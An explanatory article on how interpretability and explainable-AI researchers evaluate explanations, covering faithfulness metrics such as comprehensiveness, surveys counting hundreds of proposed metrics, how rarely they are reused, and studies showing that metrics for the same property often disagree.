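# Why Interpretability Research Keeps Inventing Metrics and Rarely Reuses Them

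## What does an interpretability metric measure?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain why a model behaves as it does, often by studying its internal workings. Modern AI models are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Automated training on data sets the parameters' values. Engineers choose the training procedure but not what the network learns from it, and reading the parameters afterwards tells them very little. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces attempts to work out what networks have learned back to studies of small networks in the 1960s and 1980s, though most of the work dates from after 2010.

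Explainable AI (XAI) is the older and broader part of the field, and it mostly explains single predictions to people, such as a system's decision to turn down a loan application. Mechanistic interpretability tries to identify the internal computations that produce a behaviour. Researchers in both areas have to show that their explanations are good, usually with a metric, which is a procedure that turns some quality of an explanation into a number.

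### Four kinds of explanation

A feature attribution gives each part of an input a score for its importance to the output. The parts might be the words of a film review or the pixels of an image, where the scores form a heat map called a saliency map. Some attribution methods compute how much a tiny change in each word or pixel would change the output. Others, such as the widely used LIME, run the model on many altered copies of the input and fit a simple model to the outputs. Both kinds of method identify which parts of the input mattered but don't show what the network did with them.

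A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes an input. If a probe can tell nouns from verbs using only the activations of the sixth layer, that layer contains information about parts of speech. This doesn't show that the model uses the information, because later layers may not depend on it.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are separate networks that rewrite a model's activations in a more readable form. An SAE has a dictionary of features, several times more than the activation has dimensions, and it must rebuild each activation from only a few of them. To name a feature, a researcher or an automated pipeline identifies what the text passages that activate it most strongly have in common.

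A circuit is a subset of a model's components, and the connections between them, that a researcher claims carries out a particular behaviour. The best-known example is the induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences. After "A B C … A B", it predicts C. In small language models, it consists of two kinds of attention heads, which are components that move information between positions in a text. One kind copies information about each word to the next position, and the other uses that information to find what followed B the first time.

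### Scoring without an answer key

Scoring an ordinary classifier is easy in principle. If the test pictures are labelled "cat" or "dog", the error rate is the share that the classifier gets wrong. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) sets out the equivalent calculation for explanations, which measures the error by comparing an explanation with the correct one. This correct explanation, called the ground truth, is generally unavailable for a neural network, and anyone who had it would have little use for the explanation method.

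Hedström and colleagues point out that without ground truth, nobody can establish a metric's validity either, meaning whether it measures the quality it should. But its reliability, meaning whether it gives similar results under similar conditions, can still be tested. In what is called meta-evaluation, they therefore tested metrics for two faults: scores that change a lot when the input or model changes slightly, and scores that barely change when they scramble the input or model. Passing these tests is necessary but doesn't establish validity, because a metric can be consistently wrong, like a bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high.

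An obvious remedy is to build test cases whose answer is known in advance. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) points out that "ground truth" can mean either the features that determine the label in the data or the features that the model used. For example, in an artificial set of images, each image might show a digit on a photographic background, with the digit as the label. If certain backgrounds happen to accompany certain digits, a model might learn to rely on the background. A saliency map that highlights the background would then correctly show what the model used, even though the digit determines the label. Interpretability needs ground truth about what the model used, and controlling the data alone does not guarantee it.

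Controlling the model as well gives researchers correct answers about its behaviour to check a method against. The benchmark *Pando* (2026) uses models whose behaviour follows a known decision tree, a branching series of simple tests. It scores a method by how much the method improves predictions of the model's behaviour on new cases, beyond what one could learn by questioning the model. *Pando* covers only models made for the purpose, so a method that succeeds on them may still fail on a commercial language model whose rules nobody built in.

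### Properties and metrics

Without an answer key, researchers pick a quality that a good explanation ought to have and measure that instead. The quality is a property, and the procedure that puts a number on it is the metric. Faithfulness is a property. "Delete the top three words and record how far the model's confidence falls" is a metric for it. Hedström and colleagues sort the properties in use into six groups:

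- faithfulness, or agreement with what the model does
- robustness, or steadiness when the input barely changes
- localisation, or whether the highlighted area falls on the relevant object
- randomisation, or whether the explanation changes when someone scrambles the model
- complexity, or how many features the explanation involves
- conformity with formal axioms

*Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (Gipiškis and Kurasova, 2026) draws on eleven earlier surveys and describes the step from property to metric as neither unique nor exact. Several metrics can target the same property and lead to different conclusions. Inconsistent naming adds to the problem, because papers use the same metric name for different procedures and research groups use different names for the same property.

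Faithfulness matters most here, and people most often mistake plausibility for it. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. In the paper's example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome there, since the judge has no reason to doubt it. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because if they understood the model well enough to do so, they would not need the explanation.

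The two properties come apart in practice. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, assembled seven text data sets in which people had marked the passages that support each answer, and scored several attribution methods both for agreement with those marks and for faithfulness. On film reviews, attention weights (numbers inside the network that set how much it draws on each word) agreed better with the human marks than LIME did, 0.417 against 0.280 on a scale from 0 to 1. On one of the faithfulness metrics the order was reversed, with 0.187 for LIME and 0.129 for attention. Since the scores concern different properties, they do not contradict each other. (Metrics for the *same* property can also disagree, which is harder to excuse.)

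A faithfulness metric needs an assumption that connects faithfulness to something observable. Jacovi and Goldberg found three in the literature. The first is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, so a method that explains two such models differently must be unfaithful. The second is that a model makes similar predictions on similar inputs if and only if it reasons about them similarly. The third is that some parts of the input matter more than others and contribute independently, which justifies experiments that delete the important parts. None of the three is safe to assume, and Jacovi and Goldberg do not endorse them all. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their results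 vary across tasks and models.

### Three levels of evaluation

Metrics also differ in whether they involve people. The usual classification, from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017), has three levels.

Functionally-grounded evaluation uses a formal quantity, such as the number of features in an explanation, as a proxy for the explanation's quality. It involves no human subjects and is cheap and quick. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that the proxy corresponds to something useful. They also allow it when a method is immature or human experiments would be unethical.

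In human-grounded evaluation, lay people do simplified tasks. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an input and an explanation, or say what change to the input would change the output. Lay people are easier to recruit and cheaper than specialists, and the experimenter can isolate one factor, such as time pressure.

In application-grounded evaluation, experts use a system's explanations in their real work. For example, doctors use them to diagnose patients, and the researcher measures whether the doctors catch more errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding baseline, which is how much explanations written by other humans would help with the same task. Success at this level is strong evidence that a system serves its purpose, but it is also the most expensive evidence to obtain.

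Higher levels generally provide better evidence of usefulness, but this ordering doesn't hold for faithfulness, as an invented case from Jacovi and Goldberg shows. Suppose an explanation system highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users soon trust the sensible-looking explanations and distrust the silly ones, and their decisions improve. The system could score very well in a study with experts, even though its highlights have nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

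Doshi-Velez and Kim say that the claim should match the type of evaluation. Researchers cannot use a proxy test to show that doctors will benefit, or a study of doctors to show what the network computed. According to Gipiškis and Kurasova, researchers rely heavily on proxy tests that don't involve people.

### One score, worked by hand

For example, a classifier might label film reviews as positive or negative and give one review a 0.90 probability of being positive. An attribution method ranks the review's words by importance. If we delete the three top-ranked words and run the classifier on the rest, the probability falls to 0.30, so the score is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60.

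DeYoung and colleagues call this metric comprehensiveness and write it as

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

where $x$ is the review, $r$ is the set of words that the explanation picks out, and $m(x)_j$ is the probability that the model gives to class $j$, the class it predicted for the full review. If the prediction depended on those words, removing them should lower it. A score near zero suggests that they made little difference, and a negative score means that the model became more confident without them. A companion metric, sufficiency, keeps only the chosen words and deletes the rest. If the three words alone gave 0.85, sufficiency would be 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05, and here a low score is the good one.

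The subtraction is trivial, but someone had to make several decisions before there was anything to subtract.

The score depends on how many words are removed. Suppose that deleting one word would have left the probability at 0.70 and deleting ten would have left it at 0.15. The same explanation of the same prediction then scores 0.20, 0.60 or 0.75. DeYoung and colleagues used two rules. One removes as many words as human annotators marked on average in that data set. The other removes the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent in turn and averages the results, an idea adapted from earlier work on images. *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations* (2024) goes from 10 to 100 percent in steps of 10, and counts only words that contribute positively to the prediction. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) instead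 ranks words by the absolute size of their scores. A word like "dull", which counts strongly against "positive", can then be among the first removed, and removing it would raise the probability and lower the comprehensiveness score.

A metric that deletes words must also specify how to handle the gap they leave. Researchers can close it up or fill it with a placeholder that stands for an unknown word. *Counterfactual Evaluation for Explainable AI* (2021) reports separate scores for the two options, partly because one type of model in its experiments takes inputs of a fixed size, so words cannot simply be removed. Deleted pixels in an image have to be replaced, and researchers use black, an average colour or a blur. Gipiškis and Kurasova warn that the results of Deletion AUC, a close relative of comprehensiveness that is common for images, are highly sensitive to this choice. The altered input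 may be unlike anything in the model's training data, and the model's confidence may drop for that reason alone. An attribution method could even score well by picking the pixels whose removal looks most unnatural.

The metric can also give a poor score to an explanation that correctly identifies an important word. If the review calls the film both "superb" and "wonderful", deleting one of the words may barely change the prediction, because the other still supports it. The assumption that words contribute independently fails in this case.

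The remaining choice is which output to read. The example uses the probability of the class the model predicted, whether or not that class was correct, because the explanation is supposed to account for what the model did. But probabilities bunch up near 0 and 1, and some researchers prefer the model's raw scores before conversion to probabilities. For two classes, the difference between those raw scores equals the log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$. On that scale, the fall from 0.90 to 0.30 is about 3.0. If a second review's probability falls from 0.999 to 0.90, its comprehensiveness is only 0.10, but its fall in log-odds is about 4.7. The first explanation therefore looks better when measured by probability, and the second when measured by log-odds. DeYoung and colleagues mention another option, which is to count how many top-ranked words must be removed before the predicted class changes.

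A score of 0.60 means little without something to compare it with, so DeYoung and colleagues also scored a random ordering of the words. On film reviews, the random ordering scored 0.058, and LIME's 0.187 looks respectable by comparison. Neither number is directly comparable with the 0.60 worked out above, because both are averages over several amounts of deletion.

Researchers can run the same experiment inside a model, on components instead of words. To test a circuit, they ablate it, replacing the components' activations with reference values that they again have to choose, and measure how much of the behaviour disappears. Barez and colleagues recommend a necessity score based on the ratio of the scores before and after ablation, whereas comprehensiveness uses the difference. A fall from 0.90 to 0.30 would give a necessity score of 1 − 0.30/0.90, or about 0.67.

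### Inventing, changing and reusing

Metrics have so many settings that it is easy to confuse inventing a new metric, changing an existing one, and reusing one unchanged.

Inventing a metric means proposing a new procedure. Fewer metrics are entirely new than the number of new names suggests. For example, DeYoung and colleagues partly adapted comprehensiveness from earlier deletion tests for text.

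Changing a metric means keeping its idea but altering the procedure, often for good reasons. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) notes that ordinary deletion treats the three chosen words alike, even if the explanation rates one far above the others. Its "soft" comprehensiveness blanks out part of each word's numerical representation, removing more for words the explanation rates as more important. *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (2024) instead divides the score by the fall in probability when every word is deleted. If the classifier gives an empty review 0.20 for "positive", that fall is 0.70, and the 0.60 from the worked example becomes 0.60/0.70, or about 0.86.

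Reusing a metric means running the same procedure with the same settings, so that differences between the new scores and the old ones come from the methods, models or data and not from the metric. For example, *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) keeps DeYoung and colleagues' definitions, including the five percentages from 1 to 50, and compares its own evaluation method with them.

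By this definition, researchers who report "comprehensiveness" with different percentages or a different filler have changed the metric, even if they cite the original and keep its name. Their results may be sound, but readers cannot compare them directly with earlier ones. Counting reuse by name alone will therefore overestimate it.

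## How many metrics are there, and how often are they reused?

Researchers in explainable AI often complain that everyone evaluates explanations differently, but they seldom give numbers. For example, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) write in *Bridging the Gap in XAI* that studies use different metrics, which makes results hard to compare, but they don't count anything. Other researchers have counted, and their reviews leave little doubt that the field has produced hundreds of metrics. The reviews contain much less information about reuse, because the reviewers mostly recorded who proposed a metric and not who used it afterwards.

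### Papers with and without metrics

Authors can reuse a metric only if they evaluate their explanations, and many don't. For *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), Nauta, Trienes and colleagues searched twelve leading computer science conferences from 2014 to 2020 for papers with words like "explain" or "interpret" in the title. They found 606, of which 312 were full papers that introduced a new explanation method. Of those 312, 33 percent offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that look reasonable and that the authors may have picked for that reason. Quantitative evaluation appeared in 58 percent and a study with human subjects in 22 percent, and some papers had both. Fewer than a quarter of the human studies involved domain experts, so only about one new method in twenty was tested with them.

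Evaluation practice improved somewhat over the period. The share of papers with quantitative evaluation rose slightly and the share with only anecdotes fell, while user studies stayed at around 20 percent. But many of the quantitative evaluations were narrow. Nauta and colleagues sorted them by twelve properties and found that 73 papers had measured only one. That property was often coherence, their term for something close to plausibility, and a coherence score doesn't measure whether the explanation is faithful.

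*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) puts the share of papers with human evaluation at 0.7 percent, far below the earlier figure of 22 percent. Most of the gap probably comes from which papers were counted. Nauta and colleagues looked at new methods from selective conferences, whereas the 0.7 percent refers to every paper in Scopus, a large database of academic publications, with a term like "explainable AI" in its title or abstract. Very few of these also mentioned tests or trials with people. Of 237 that did, 54 percent contained a human evaluation. The method misses user studies that aren't mentioned in the abstract, so 0.7 percent is probably too low, but it is still a better guide than 22 percent to what a typical explainable AI paper contains.

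Many XAI researchers apply an existing tool such as LIME to a medical or financial model, and a typical paper may not introduce a method at all. *What's meant by explainable model* (2023) reviews 187 such application papers and concludes that most present a model as explainable without evaluating the explanation method they adopted. Evaluation was common only in papers that proposed their own method or compared several. A large part of the literature therefore neither invents metrics nor reuses them.

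### Four hundred metrics or forty-one

In *Evaluating the necessity of the multiple metrics for assessing explainable AI* (2024), Pawlicki, Pawlicka and colleagues systematically reviewed metrics and applied them experimentally to selected explanation methods in cybersecurity. According to Gipiškis and Kurasova, Pawlicki's team identified close to a hundred metrics. The team concluded that the variety helps people understand AI systems, but that some metrics duplicate others, some don't work well, and the collection as a whole causes confusion.

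The most extensive count comes from Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*. They followed references in existing surveys back to the papers that first proposed each metric. They considered 1,459 papers, read 866 in full, and kept 362 that proposed a metric or a variant of one. Some of these papers contained several, so the total came to more than 400 metrics, even though the review excluded evaluations that need human subjects. Dembinsky and colleagues then merged metrics with similar procedures into 41 groups.

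They also compared their review with 30 others, whose lists range from 6 metrics to 86, partly because many of the reviews cover a single application or a single kind of explanation. (Dembinsky and colleagues put Pawlicki and colleagues' list at 86, but the length of a list depends on who counts it.) Another of the reviews, by Le and colleagues, considered only metrics already available in public software toolkits and still found 86, so a lack of code can't be the only reason researchers write new metrics.

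The 41 groups vary widely in size. The largest, with 119 publications, contains metrics that compare an explanation with a known or human-marked answer. Tests that change the input in the order the explanation suggests have 75, and measures of an explanation's size have 51. These three groups account for about 45 percent of all the entries. The median group has five publications, and eight groups have only one. These figures don't measure popularity, because Dembinsky and colleagues collected proposals. The 75 publications in the second group are closer to 75 proposals of different versions of the deletion test than to 75 uses of the same one.

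Whether the field has 400 metrics or 41 depends on what counts as the same metric. Many of the 400 differ only in their settings, evaluation set-up or data-set-specific details, so 400 overstates the number of distinct ideas. But grouping them into 41 hides differences that affect results. Two versions of comprehensiveness, one that deletes one word and one that deletes ten, would naturally fall into the same group, yet they can give the same explanation scores of 0.20 and 0.75, as in the worked example above. The boundaries between groups are also a matter of judgement. Nauta and colleagues list 29 kinds of quantitative evaluation, and they count deleting a single feature, deleting features one after another, and deleting everything the explanation marks as relevant as separate kinds. Dembinsky and colleagues instead divide such tests by whether the explanation guides the changes to the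 input.

The inconsistent naming that Pawlicki and colleagues documented makes counting even harder. Counting by name lowers the total when different metrics share a name and raises it when one metric has two names. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

Gipiškis and Kurasova list five problems besides naming that recur across their eleven surveys, all published between 2021 and 2025. Researchers introduce metrics without stating which property they target, and report results without the context in which they hold. Few researchers who propose a metric analyze how sensitive or stable it is. When metrics disagree, researchers rarely acknowledge the disagreement or try to interpret it. Many metrics are defined only in theory, with no code that others could run. Gipiškis and Kurasova propose a standard documentation form, the Evaluation Card, to address all five problems.

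Gipiškis and Kurasova show that people who review XAI metrics keep running into the same difficulties, though they don't report how many surveys mention each one. Their review isn't further independent evidence, because the eleven surveys it covers include those by Nauta, Pawlicki and Dembinsky and their colleagues.

### From proposals to reuse

None of these counts is a reuse rate. Suppose that a field has ten metrics and that researchers have used them 1,000 times in all. They might have used each one 100 times, or they might have used one metric 991 times and the other nine once each. A list of metrics has ten entries in both cases, but in the second case the field has in effect settled on a standard. An index called Hill–Shannon diversity separates the two:

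$$D = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of all uses that goes to metric $i$. The result is the number of equally popular metrics that would produce the same amount of variety. It is 10 in the first case and about 1.07 in the second. Calculating it requires data on how often people used each metric, which a catalogue of proposals doesn't record.

Nauta and colleagues come closest to measuring reuse in XAI. They list the papers that applied each of their 29 kinds of evaluation, drawing on the 312 papers with new methods and another 49 that applied or evaluated existing ones. About 60 papers compared explanations with expectations based on domain knowledge, about 40 measured the size of explanations, and about 30 deleted or added features step by step. The main ideas therefore do spread from paper to paper, but eight of the 29 kinds appear in just two papers each.

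But papers can share an idea without reusing a metric. Among the papers that deleted features step by step, some reported the average change in log-odds, some the area under a curve, some the steepness of the curve, and some the number of features needed to change the decision, so a reader could not put their results in one table. When metrics are grouped by category, most of the apparent reuse may involve modified procedures, but finding out how much would require going back to the individual papers.

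Dembinsky and colleagues' search suggests that a sizeable literature does evaluate explanations with metrics from earlier work. Towards the end of the search, most of the newly found papers without a metric of their own cited proposals that were already in the collection. The researchers did not search for later papers that cited the proposals, because there would have been too many to manage, and they excluded papers that only applied existing metrics. That exclusion was sensible for a catalogue of metrics, but it removed the papers that a study of reuse would need.

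Metrics seem harder to reuse for a different kind of explanation. Dembinsky and colleagues judge that 17 of their 41 groups of metrics could apply to explanations written in ordinary language, but they found published examples for only 2. For concept explanations, which describe a prediction through human-level ideas such as "striped", 22 groups seem suitable and 6 have published examples. The papers the review excluded may contain more examples, so these gaps are probably smaller than they appear.

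All of this evidence concerns XAI. Nauta and colleagues' sample stops in 2020, before most of the work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and Dembinsky and colleagues' classification has no category for SAEs or circuits. These reviews therefore can't confirm that mechanistic interpretability researchers rarely reuse metrics, though that may well be true.

### How to measure reuse

A proper study would begin with a fixed set of papers, such as everything on SAEs and circuits from a chosen period, including preprints and blog posts. For every evaluation in every paper, readers would record the metric's name, formula, settings and source. At least two people would independently label each metric as invented, changed or reused. Reuse of each new metric should be counted over the same length of time, perhaps two years, since a metric published last month has had no time to spread. A team's reuse of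 its own metric should be counted separately, because it doesn't show that anyone else has adopted it.

Such a study could report two rates that are easy to confuse: the share of metrics that another group ever used unchanged, and the share of evaluations that used an existing metric unchanged. If 90 out of 100 metrics are never used after their first paper and the other ten appear in nearly every paper, the first rate is only 10 percent, even though most evaluations reuse a metric. The share of evaluations matters more for comparing results across papers.

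Citation counts would be a misleading measure of how often metrics are reused. Dembinsky and colleagues observe that researchers usually introduce a metric in the same paper as a new explanation method, and someone who cites the paper may be using only the method. Shared code is better evidence. If two projects call the same function from the same library with the same settings, they have reused the metric in the strict sense. But a search of public code would miss researchers who wrote their own version of a metric, as well as every metric that never had public code.

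### Is interpretability unusual?

Like interpretability metrics, benchmarks for large language models have to turn an abstract quality, such as reasoning, into a score. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. Those papers came from an initial pool of 46,114 from six conferences on machine learning and language processing. Of the 445, 53.4 percent gave any evidence of their benchmark's construct validity, and 16.0 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most papers defined the quality they meant to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested.

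So weak validation is not unique to interpretability. Bean and colleagues' 445 benchmarks, like Dembinsky and colleagues' 362 publications, are a count of inventions, so there is no reuse rate to compare. Unlike interpretability metrics, though, most of the benchmarks share a scoring rule. 81.3 percent of them use exact matching for at least part of their scoring, which means an answer is right if it is identical to the reference answer. Benchmark designers can keep this rule while writing new questions because their questions have reference answers, and explanations of neural networks generally don't.

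Roughly four in ten of the benchmarks contain data from earlier ones, but Bean and colleagues advise designers to prefer new data, partly because old questions may have ended up in the models' training data. This objection applies less directly to interpretability, because a deletion test has no questions for a model to memorise. The closest risk is that researchers will build their methods to do well on a familiar metric. Dembinsky and colleagues note that this already happens with counterfactual explanations, which show a small change to the input that would alter the prediction. The methods that generate these explanations often optimise the same quantities that researchers later use to evaluate them.

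Classifying metrics as invented, changed or reused may also be hard to do consistently. In Bean and colleagues' study, two specialists used a shared list of questions to review the same 46 papers. Their average agreement was 0.524, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

In psychology, researchers have measured reuse directly. *Psychological measures aren't toothbrushes* (Elson, Hussey and colleagues, 2023) used an American Psychological Association database, which records the tests and questionnaires used in each study, to show that psychologists use most measures only once or twice. However, seven tests, including the Beck Depression Inventory, have more than 10,000 recorded uses each. Almost all widely used tests come from clinical psychology.

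Psychology has problems similar to those described in the XAI reviews. Elson and colleagues found 19 different tests called "theory of planned behavior questionnaire" and 15 called "job satisfaction scale", as well as tests that measure one thing under several names. Psychologists also drop questions from a test or change how they score it, but keep the original name. Interpretability researchers do the same when they report "comprehensiveness" but delete a different share of the words.

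*A Fragmented Field* (Anvari, Alsalti and colleagues, 2025) combined two of the association's databases covering about 30 years. It found that psychologists publish thousands of new measures and constructs (the qualities that measures are meant to capture) every year, and that fragmentation is increasing, whereas Elson and colleagues had found it roughly constant. The two teams share four members and rely on much the same records, so their findings are not independent, but neither analysis found that psychology converges on standards as it matures.

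The online supplement to *A Fragmented Field* reports a Hill–Shannon diversity of 1,626 for psychology as a whole, which means the variety is as great as if psychologists divided their work equally among 1,626 measures. The figure is 919 for personality and social psychology, 499 for health and clinical psychology, and 132 for cognitive psychology. These differences partly reflect the size of each subfield, so they don't prove that cognitive psychologists are better at sharing measures. The 1,626 figure also can't be compared directly with the 400 metrics in XAI, because the first is weighted by use and the second is a count of proposals. But psychology does show that a much older discipline, with a database of its tests, can go on inventing measures for decades without settling on a common set.

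In *Proliferation of measures contributes to advancing psychological science*, Iliescu, Greiff and colleagues (2024) replied to Elson and colleagues that having many measures need not be a failure. Tests have to suit different languages, ages and purposes, and competing theories need their own measures. Psychopathy, for example, has many tests because psychologists have many theories of what it is. Iliescu and colleagues say that researchers soon drop most new measures or keep them for special purposes, and a few become widely used. If so, a healthy field would produce a long list of measures used once or twice each, and we can't tell from the numbers alone whether a field is healthy or everyone in it ignores everyone else's work.

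Their best example is general mental ability, which may have more tests than any other psychological construct. The results agree closely, which is much of the reason psychologists trust the tests. XAI researchers could defend their own long list of metrics the same way if different faithfulness metrics produce similar results for the same explanations.

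## Do metrics for the same property agree?

Metrics for the same property often disagree. When researchers score the same explanations with several faithfulness metrics, some produce similar rankings, while others produce rankings that look unrelated or reversed. In *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, Chan, Kong and Liang (2022) give a small example. They trained a classifier on film reviews and used four attribution methods to explain its prediction for the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". The methods included LIME and word omission, which scores each word by how far the predicted probability falls without it.

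Word omission scored best of the four explanations on sufficiency, which keeps only the top-ranked words, and LIME scored worst. Chan and colleagues then used a decision-flip metric, which measures the share of words that must be removed, starting with the top-ranked, before the predicted class changes. LIME came first and word omission last on that metric, so anyone using only one of the two metrics would have missed the disagreement.

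### How a filler can reverse a ranking

A single metric can also disagree with itself when someone changes its settings. Take the film review from the worked example, which the classifier rates as positive with a probability of 0.90, and suppose that two attribution methods each pick three words from it. Method A picks "superb", "moving" and "flawless", and method B picks "is", "a" and "film". (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

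Suppose a researcher replaces the chosen words with blanks, which are placeholders for unknown words. Blanking out A's words lowers the probability to 0.40, which gives A a comprehensiveness score of 0.50. Blanking out B's words leaves three blanks in a row in the opening sentence, which is unlike anything in the classifier's training data. The probability falls to 0.30, so B scores higher than A, at 0.60.

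A colleague repeats the test but has a language model fill each gap with a likely word. B's words become "was", "the" and "movie", and the probability barely changes, to 0.87, so B scores 0.03. A's words become "good", "long" and "funny", and the probability falls to 0.55, so A scores higher, at 0.35.

The colleague's result looks more sensible, but substituting likely words can make the original word look less important than it is. Given the rest of a glowing review, the language model tends to supply more praise, so the test understates how much the classifier relied on "superb". Blanks can have the opposite effect.

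In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) faced the same choice for models that read scanned documents. They replaced random parts of the documents with each candidate filler and chose the one that reduced the model's performance least. For one model's text input, this was the mask token, a standard placeholder for a hidden word. They reasoned that every filler removes information, so any extra damage probably comes from the unnatural input. This rule is sensible, but a filler can also do little damage because it leaves some of the information in place, as likely words do.

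### Telling real explanations from random ones

If faithfulness metrics disagree, researchers need some way to decide which to trust. Chan and colleagues proposed a score for the metrics themselves, called diagnosticity:

$$D(F) = P(u \succ_F v \mid u \succ v)$$

Here $u$ and $v$ are two explanations of the same prediction, $u \succ v$ means that $u$ is more faithful, and $u \succ_F v$ means that metric $F$ rates $u$ as more faithful. Diagnosticity is therefore the probability that the metric gives the more faithful explanation the higher rating. A perfect metric would score 100 percent, and random guessing would score 50 percent.

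Estimating diagnosticity requires pairs of explanations in which the more faithful one is known, but metrics are needed because this ground truth is missing. Chan and colleagues therefore took one explanation in each pair from a real attribution method and made the other by giving every word a random importance between 0 and 1. The random explanation does not depend on the model, so the real one is very likely to be more faithful. They prove that if the chance that it isn't is $\varepsilon$, the measured diagnosticity is off by at most $\varepsilon$.

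The study tested six metrics on three text data sets and two classifiers, with 8,000 pairs for each combination. One classifier used BERT, a 2018 language model, and the other was a simpler convolutional network.

| Metric | BERT | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% |
| Monotonicity | 73.3% | 74.9% |
| Correlation of importance with probability | 66.9% | 71.0% |
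| Share of words needed to change the class | 67.6% | 64.0% |
| Whether deleting the top word changes the class | 8.1% | 10.5% |

Deleting one word rarely changes the predicted class, so the metric in the last row usually gives both explanations the same score. Ties count as failures, so the result doesn't mean that the metric scores random explanations higher nine times out of ten. Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, partly because they take little compute. Each needs at most five extra runs of the classifier per explanation, while monotonicity needed 193 on average for the longest reviews.

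The recommendation depends on $\varepsilon$ being small, and nobody measured it. It may not be small, because a random explanation of a short sentence can be right by luck and a real method can be badly wrong about a particular model. If $\varepsilon$ were 5 percent, the proof would no longer guarantee that comprehensiveness beats monotonicity on BERT, where the gap is 3.4 percentage points. The test may also favour some metrics, such as comprehensiveness, which works by deleting words. Some of the "real" explanations came from word omission, which finds important words the same way.

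Scoring a real explanation above a random one is a weak test of a metric, because researchers usually want to compare two real methods. Two metrics that are each right on 75 percent of pairs could still disagree on half of them if their errors fall on different pairs. The decision-flip metric that contradicted sufficiency on the cop story also scores real explanations above random ones in about two thirds of cases.

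### Twenty metrics and seventeen methods

Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) made a much larger comparison in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*. They applied 20 metrics, 11 of which measure faithfulness, to 17 methods that produce saliency maps. They used images, 3D scans and point clouds (sets of points that describe an object's surface), with three data sets and three models for each type of data, for a total of 7,560 combinations.

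Those eleven metrics agree about some methods. On images, LIME never ranked higher than ninth. But occlusion, which covers one patch of the image at a time and records the effect, ranked second on one faithfulness metric and sixteenth on another. Even metrics built on the same idea can rank the same method very differently. A method that traces importance through a model's attention layers came first on three metrics that remove parts of the image in order of importance, and sixteenth on another metric that does much the same thing.

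Klein and colleagues also tested how common this is. For each method, they checked whether the ranks from different metrics were closer together than random ranks would be, at a significance level of 10 percent. On images, the metrics agreed in a large majority of cases for three methods, including Expected Gradients, but in only about 27 percent of cases for four others, including occlusion. These figures combine metrics for faithfulness, robustness and complexity. The 27 percent is probably too low, because a test on eleven metrics or fewer will miss moderate agreement. The spread was about the same across image data sets and models, so choosing a different data set is unlikely to make the metrics agree.

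Klein and colleagues reviewed 18 earlier studies and found that researchers typically apply only one or two metrics per property, so most earlier studies would not have noticed disagreement between metrics. Studies had reached contradictory conclusions about GradCAM, a popular method for image models, depending on the set-up.

Agreement can also be misleading, because metrics may share a flaw. The three complexity metrics almost always agreed, but they gave higher complexity scores to maps that highlight one compact region than to maps that scatter importance over isolated pixels. Klein and colleagues think most people would say the opposite. The metrics agree because all three treat each pixel separately and don't account for its position.

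On the 3D scans, three faithfulness metrics that disagree on images ranked all 17 methods in the same order, which is mostly the order of the methods in the results table. This could happen if many scores were tied and the software broke ties by position in the list. If so, the identical rankings would not be evidence that the metrics agree.

Klein and colleagues recommend ranking the methods on each of many metrics, then reporting the average and spread of each method's ranks. This makes disagreement visible, but the average still depends on which metrics are included. For example, including five versions of the deletion test gives that idea five times the weight of one represented by a single metric.

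### More agreement on documents

Saifullah and colleagues found more agreement among metrics for document models. They applied 13 attribution methods and 17 metrics to four models and eight data sets, and measured how strongly the metrics' rankings of the methods correlated. Five faithfulness metrics correlated strongly with one another, including sufficiency and the area over the perturbation curve, which measures how quickly the model's output falls as parts of the input are removed. Another metric correlated moderately with these five, at about 0.5 to 0.65.

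One possible reason is that Saifullah and colleagues used the same fillers, and the same division of each document into words and image patches, for all their deletion metrics. That would fit the filler example, but their data, models and methods also differ from those in the earlier study, so we can't tell from the comparison whether this is the reason.

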